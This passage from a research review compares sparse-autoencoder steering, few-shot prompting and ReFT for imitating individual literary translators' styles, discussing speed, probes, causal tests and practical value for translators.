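Multi-shot prompting is slow because the model has to take all 20 demonstrations into account for every token it generates. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering produced 25.1 tokens per second and multi-shot prompting 16.8, which makes steering about 50% faster. It was 34% faster on Llama and 14% faster on Gemma 2 2B. Activation addition, ReFT and the written guidelines were all roughly as fast as SAE steering, so speed is a good reason to avoid a long prompt but doesn't favor SAEs over the simpler alternatives.

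Scalena and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 200 for *Crime and Punishment*. As they added examples, SAE steering kept improving its P score and ran at a nearly constant speed, because it uses the examples only to choose the latents beforehand. Multi-shot prompting got slower as the number of examples grew. At around 50 examples, the prompt became too long for the model to take in or for the computer's memory to hold, and prompting performance fell sharply. The results for French and for the smaller Gemma followed the same pattern.

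This is the clearest advantage of steering in the study, but it depends on the model. Gemma 2 can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, while Llama 3.1, which the team left out of this test, can take in about 128,000, enough for several hundred such paragraphs. The test compared SAE steering only with prompting. ReFT also learns from examples and might have improved just as much with 200 of them.

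### Steering against prompting on other tasks

SAE steering had not matched prompting before. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on the same two Gemma models. The aim was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

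Across 500 concepts for each layer tested, prompting averaged 0.894, SAE steering 0.165, and a form of activation addition 0.239. A low-rank form of ReFT scored 0.741, much higher than the other two steering methods, so ReFT did well in both studies.

The main difference is that the concepts in the benchmark have names and H1's style does not. A prompt can tell the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and these models were trained to follow instructions. The nearest equivalent in the translation study is the list of guidelines from GPT-4o, which had the lowest or joint lowest P score of any personalization method on all three models. Demonstrations worked better than descriptions, and SAE steering did about as well as demonstrations.

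The SAE methods also differed. Wu and colleagues used one latent per concept, chosen by its automatically written label, and they acknowledge that poor labels partly caused the low score. Choosing the latent from training examples instead didn't help (0.157), but this method also used only one latent, while the translation study uses 40.

Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents by matching their activity to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but still fell short of prompting. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so in products.

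Steering has outperformed prompting in some comparisons, usually with more data. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had models ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, his method worked better than a written instruction for five of the seven kinds. For questions about the scope of a claim, up to 93% of the steered outputs were the right kind, compared with 26% for the instruction. But he built the steering vectors from at least 10,000 examples of each kind, so this is hardly evidence of how well steering works with 20 paragraphs.

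*Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to translation. It used SAE latents to control which language a model writes in, with models from the same families. When the task was to translate an English sentence, steered models wrote in the right language 92% of the time, slightly less often than prompted models. They also scored far lower on overlap with a reference translation, mainly because they kept writing after finishing the translation.

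Steering did better on a harder task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to read a passage and a question in English and answer in another language. It answered in Spanish 29% of the time when the prompt asked for Spanish, 80% with steering alone and 95% with both. For German, neither method alone reached 40%, but the combination reached 84%. Zwirner and colleagues reported the best of several latents, which somewhat inflates the steering figures. Still, the gain from combining the methods is large. Scalena and colleagues tested prompting and steering only as alternatives, so an obvious next experiment would be to add SAE steering to a prompt with 20 demonstrations.

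A different way of choosing latents might also improve the method. It chooses them by their activity just after the model has read a translation, whereas Cho and colleagues use activity while the model is writing. When they adapted several older methods to do this, including one that ranks latents by mutual information, all of them improved. They also found that using latents associated with failure made performance worse, so it would be worth testing whether demoting latents helps the translation method at all.

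### Imitation by newer models

The three models in the translation study date from 2024. The evidence so far mostly suggests that stronger models also have trouble picking up a style from a few examples without steering. *Catch Me If You Can?* (September 2025) gave language models five writing samples by an ordinary author and found that they struggled to imitate a style that nobody had described to them.

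In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each wrote in a consistent style. To score the imitations, they used a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers, which are usually close together for texts by the same author. An imitation counted as successful if it was as close to the reviewer's real texts as another text by that reviewer typically would be.

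Most of the models had difficulty with this. Their outputs tended to cluster apart from the reviewers' texts, which suggests that each model kept its own vocabulary and phrasing. Gupta and Ishihara found that Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed to do best, had copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Checking for copied text would also be useful in the translation study, since a style classifier could give a model a higher score for reusing a translator's phrases.

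Translations differ from reviews because the source text fixes the content. This makes a translator's style easier to imitate in one way, but harder in another, because it leaves less room for style to show. For literary translation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAMAS* that current models are fluent and accurate but often produce generic prose, though their concern was preserving the original author's style, not imitating a translator's. Repeating the multi-shot test with a current model would require little more than the 20 demonstrations and a newly trained classifier for each book.

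## Where style appears inside the model and what that implies for control

Prompting with 20 demonstrations and steering with SAE latents produced similar scores. Scalena and colleagues argue that the two methods also have similar effects inside the model, and that the latents act as a compact substitute for the demonstrations. Their evidence comes from the probes they had first used to choose which layer to steer.

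### Predicting the style before the translation exists

A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If such a simple calculation can recover a piece of information, the activation must contain it in an accessible form.

The team trained probes for every layer of the two Gemma models to predict whether the style classifier would label the coming translation as human or MT. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the source paragraph and all the demonstrations but hasn't written anything.

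Every prompt contained 20 demonstrations, so a probe couldn't use their number to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Half of the prompts used a human translator's translations, and the other half used the model's own default translations. The team drew new demonstrations for each test paragraph so that memorizing particular ones wouldn't help. For testing, they kept only the paragraphs on which demonstrations had a visible effect, meaning that the classifier labelled the default translation MT but attributed the new translation to the target translator once the prompt contained that translator's work.

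Accuracy peaked at about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing, at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), these models have 26 and 42 layers, so both peaks are exactly halfway through.

This shows where the model represents the difference between human and machine translation, not the difference between H1 and H2. In the May 2025 version, Scalena and colleagues described the probe as predicting one of three labels (MT, H1 or H2), which would have been evidence about individual translators. A footnote in the published version says that the probe had a single "human" label for both. A probe trained to distinguish prompts with H1's demonstrations from prompts with H2's could show where the model represents the difference between the two translators, and the team already had the data to train one.

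The probe's 95% may also reflect only which kind of demonstrations the prompt contains. This is hard to rule out because human demonstrations led to a human label in every selected test case, so a probe that detected only the demonstrations would still look like a good predictor of the outcome. The probe might not even need to detect style. A model's own default translations are easy for it to predict, so the probe could separate them from human prose using some general trace of how predictable the prompt was.

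The team left out the most informative cases, in which the prompt contains 20 human translations but the output still looks machine-made. On Gemma 2 2B, demonstrations changed the label to the target translator for only 16% of paragraphs. For the omitted cases, a probe that predicts the outcome should output "MT", while one that detects demonstrations should output "human".

### Do prompting and steering work alike?

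The team then applied the same probes to activations that they had changed with contrastive SAE steering. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Probes trained on prompted activations can tell which ones lead to human-like translations.
2. Without further training, the same probes can also tell which steered activations lead to human-like translations.
3. Steering therefore changes the activations in much the same way as demonstrations do.
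4. So the two methods probably share a mechanism, and the latents act as "internalized summaries" of the demonstrations.

The table gives the average probability of human style that the probes assigned to steered activations, grouped by what happened to the classifier's label.

| Model | Changed from MT to human | Stayed MT | Was already human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
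| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

The probe's low probabilities when steering fails strengthen the case more than its high probabilities when steering succeeds. For a given translator, steering promotes the same latents by the same rule in every paragraph, so if the probe only detected that steering had changed the activation, it would give a high probability whether or not the translation changed. The result also partly addresses the concern about demonstrations, because the steered prompts contain none.

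But the low values are also puzzling. Steering applies one fixed rule to each activation, so two steered activations can differ only if they differed before steering. Some paragraphs may have started close to the human side and needed only a small shift. Or the probe may have already placed them on the human side before steering, in which case it would be identifying easy paragraphs rather than the effect of steering. Probe scores for the same activations before steering would distinguish these possibilities, but Scalena and colleagues don't report them.

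The probe's probabilities may also be more extreme than they should be. If the team's code follows their published pseudocode, steering multiplies the whole activation by α = 5. This makes the probe's weighted sum about five times as large and pushes every probability away from 0.5. A probability of 0.63 would become 0.93, and 0.37 would become 0.07. The probe would still rank successes above failures, but how close its probabilities are to 0 or 1 wouldn't mean much.

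The values of about 0.7 also fit the argument a little poorly, because these translations already looked human without steering, and a probe that simply predicted the classifier's label should give them high values too. Scalena and colleagues note the wide margins here (±0.15 and ±0.19) and treat the result as uncertainty. The probe could also be responding to something that often accompanies a human label but is distinct from it.

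Even if steering moved activations across the probe's boundary, that would not show a shared mechanism. The probe reduces the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma 2 2B activation to a single probability, so two activations can get the same probability and differ in almost every other respect.

Some of the agreement also follows from the experiment's design. The latents come from the same layer and prompt position as the probe's input, and the team selected them for nearly the same task as the probe's, separating human translations from default ones. Moving those latents towards their averages for human text should therefore usually raise the probe's probability, regardless of how demonstrations work.

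The missing experiment is to prompt the model with the 20 demonstrations while holding the selected latents at their default levels, and see whether the style disappears. If the style survived, the demonstrations would have to work at least partly through something other than these latents.

It would be easier to check whether prompting and steering succeed on the same paragraphs. Scalena and colleagues report how often each method succeeds but not how far the successes overlap. In their printed sample from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the classifier attributed the prompted translation to H1 and labelled the steered one MT, but this is only one paragraph.

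### What a causal test looks like

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on other parts of translation. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) investigated which attention heads control the language of a translation and which preserve its meaning. Attention heads are components within a layer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

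They gave models five demonstrations and no instruction, then spoiled the demonstrations in one of two ways. To remove the information about the target language, they replaced the translations with correct ones in other languages. To remove the link in meaning, they replaced them with random sentences in the right language. Next, they took one head at a time, inserted its average output from intact prompts into a run on a spoiled prompt, and measured how far the correct next word recovered:

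Δ = log p(correct word, head restored) − log p(correct word, head not restored)

If restoring a head raises the probability of the correct word from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4.

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, less than 1% of the total, and the heads for language were mostly different from those for meaning. When Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads of each kind, the model translated without an instruction about as well as it normally did with one. According to the summary of *Translation Heads*, switching off the language heads makes the model mix languages in mid-sentence, while switching off the meaning heads makes it write fluent but inaccurate translations. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm.

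This work did not study style, but its design would carry over quite easily. One could spoil a prompt by replacing H1's translations with H2's, which preserves language and meaning, and look for components that restore H1's wording. Lasnier and colleagues also measured at the word where the intact and spoiled prompts led to the most different predictions. That word seems a better place to look for style than the end of the prompt, because two translators may agree for several words before they diverge.

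The difference between marking a style and producing it may matter in practice. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared the activity of neurons (single numbers computed within a layer) in GPT-2 Medium as it processed Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation by GPT-4. When Enkhbayar switched off 50 of the neurons that best separated the two texts, all in one layer, a score for the literary style of the model's prose rose from 0.793 to 0.997. If those neurons produced literary prose, the score should have fallen.

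This is weak evidence. Enkhbayar used three prompts, all from the same story, and a score based on features such as word length and punctuation. Switching off one neuron or five lowered the score. The largest difference between neurons' responses is 1.4 standard deviations in the text but 3.12 in the tables. The unsteered sample also nearly repeats Melville's sentence, so the model had probably memorized the passage.

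In the same study, when Enkhbayar amplified neurons that were more active on Melville, the model wrote shorter words and used more commas and semicolons, as Melville does. Amplifying a component can therefore produce a stylistic feature even if the model doesn't normally depend on that component. SAE steering could work the same way, so its success alone wouldn't establish how demonstrations work.

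### What the latents mean

In his thesis summary, Sarti writes that prompting and steering "converge on similar internal mechanisms", and he suggests that SAEs distill the demonstrations into interpretable latents. The latents are a summary in the sense that the method reduces 20 pairs of translations to a short list of latents with their average values.

Scalena and colleagues don't say what any of the latents on that list responds to. In the May 2025 version, they planned to work on this next, and in both versions they leave the underlying "personalization circuits" to future research. So the claim that the latents are interpretable rests mostly on what other researchers have found with SAEs in general.

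The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect the passages where it is most active, guess what they have in common and test the guess on new text. Enkhbayar did the first part for neurons and found some that responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and others to the boundaries between clauses. For the Gemma latents, it would be quicker to start with automatic labels like those Wu and colleagues used. These labels are often poor, but they might at least show whether the latents listed for *Pinocchio* respond to storytelling or to quotation marks.

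If one latent tracked contractions and another tracked archaic pronouns, a user who knew this could increase contractions without changing the pronouns. Without knowing what each latent tracks, the user can only adjust α, which sets the strength of all the stylistic changes at once, and SAE steering is no easier to understand than adding a vector.

Combining steering with demonstrations would also test whether the latents capture everything a model takes from the demonstrations. If they do, the combination should do little better than the demonstrations alone.

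### Shared and individual parts of a style

The probes and the main version of SAE steering both treat style as a single contrast between human and machine text. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) tests whether one direction is enough to capture an author's style. The task was to rewrite English texts, such as Reddit posts, in the style of a sample by another author.

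Tran and colleagues had a model paraphrase a writing sample several times, each time reversing one aspect of its style, such as tone, perspective or figurative language. Subtracting the activations for a paraphrase from those for the original gave a direction for that aspect. All the directions shared a large component. After the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs of directions pointed in partly opposite ways, so simply averaging the directions would cancel some of what was distinctive.

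They then steered with the common component and varied how much of the remainder they added. The common component alone scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the author's style. Adding the remainder raised the score to 0.339, and reversing it lowered the score to 0.153. The remainder therefore contains information about the author.

Combining four aspects scored 0.485, only slightly more than the 0.463 for figurative language alone. An ordinary single direction, made without reversing particular aspects, scored 0.055. Most of the improvement on this test therefore seems to come from better pairs of texts, and less from using several directions.

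Something similar may be true of translators. The direction that separates human from machine translation could be the common component, and the difference between H1 and H2 could be in the remainder. The confound is also similar, because people wrote the samples and a model wrote the paraphrases. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the common component may partly reflect that model.

### Choosing where to steer

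The most practical use of the probes was choosing which layer to steer. The layer where style is easiest to detect is plausibly also a good one to steer, but Scalena and colleagues report no results for steering Gemma at other layers.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a different rule for choosing layers when controlling which language a model writes in. At each layer, the researchers computed a vector for each of 21 languages and measured the share of variation among the vectors, *f*, that followed a single common pattern. They used 1 − *f* to measure how distinct the languages were, and chose the layers where the two measures were equal, at *f* = 0.5. Steering damages the text if the languages have too little in common, and has nothing language-specific to act on if they differ too little.

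For Gemma 2 9B, the rule selects layers 14 and 23, and the layer chosen using probes, 21, is close to the second of these. For Llama 3.1 8B, it selects layers 13 to 15, well before layer 19, where Scalena and colleagues had to steer. This somewhat supports their suspicion that layer 19 wasn't ideal. But the rule is about language, and the researchers warn that their measures don't capture stylistic fidelity. They also found that one published collection of SAEs for Llama helped very little at any layer. Scalena and colleagues used a different SAE, but this result suggests that a better layer might not have been enough.

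The rule might be worth adapting to style. The seven books have 14 human translations, and a vector could be computed for how each one differs from the default translation. The part these vectors share would represent human translation in general, and the remainder of each would represent the individual translator.

### What a translator would get from it

In a talk, Sarti (2026) said he wanted interpretability to help people who use machine translation make better-informed choices. Two of his other studies tested this kind of benefit with professionals.

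DivEMT measured how much machine translation sped up 18 translators translating into six languages. The gains were substantial for closely related languages and minimal for distant ones. According to Sarti's summary, Comet and BLEU, an older score based on matching words, corresponded poorly to these productivity differences. In QE4PE, 42 professionals corrected machine translations in which highlights marked possible errors. Their texts had 15 to 20% fewer critical errors than texts corrected without highlights, though the work took more mental effort. Whether the highlights came from a trained system, the translation model's own uncertainty or human annotators made no meaningful difference to the broad measures.

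The steering study measures quality with Comet and style with a classifier, and no translator judged the steered output. Readers might not notice the changes that raise the classifier's score, or might notice and dislike them. Testing this with human judges is feasible. Tran and colleagues asked people to compare their steered texts with those of a specially trained style model, and the judges preferred the steered text in 114 of the 185 cases where they had a preference.

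In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose criteria for whether interpretability research is useful outside its own field. The research should support a concrete action, do better than ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in realistic settings and across models, and leave unrelated abilities intact. They also ask for interventions to confirm that an explanation has identified the right components, and for tests with the people meant to benefit.

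By these standards, the steering study does fairly well on concreteness. Sarti and his co-authors published a method and code, tried them on real books, and compared them with prompting and with ReFT, a form of fine-tuning. But SAE steering matched prompting more often than it beat it, and its results varied between models. The study also lacks human judges and the intervention that would test the explanation. Orgad and colleagues don't expect all research to be useful immediately, so these gaps weaken the practical case but aren't reasons to dismiss the work.

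The probe might be more useful than the explanation built on it. If it can predict, before the model writes the first word, that steering will fail, a translation program could raise the steering strength for that paragraph or prompt with demonstrations instead. This would help even if prompting and steering worked in completely different ways.

Like steering, the probe needs access to a model's activations, and Orgad and colleagues list this requirement as a general barrier to using interpretability. A translator who uses a commercial online model can still paste 20 examples into the prompt.
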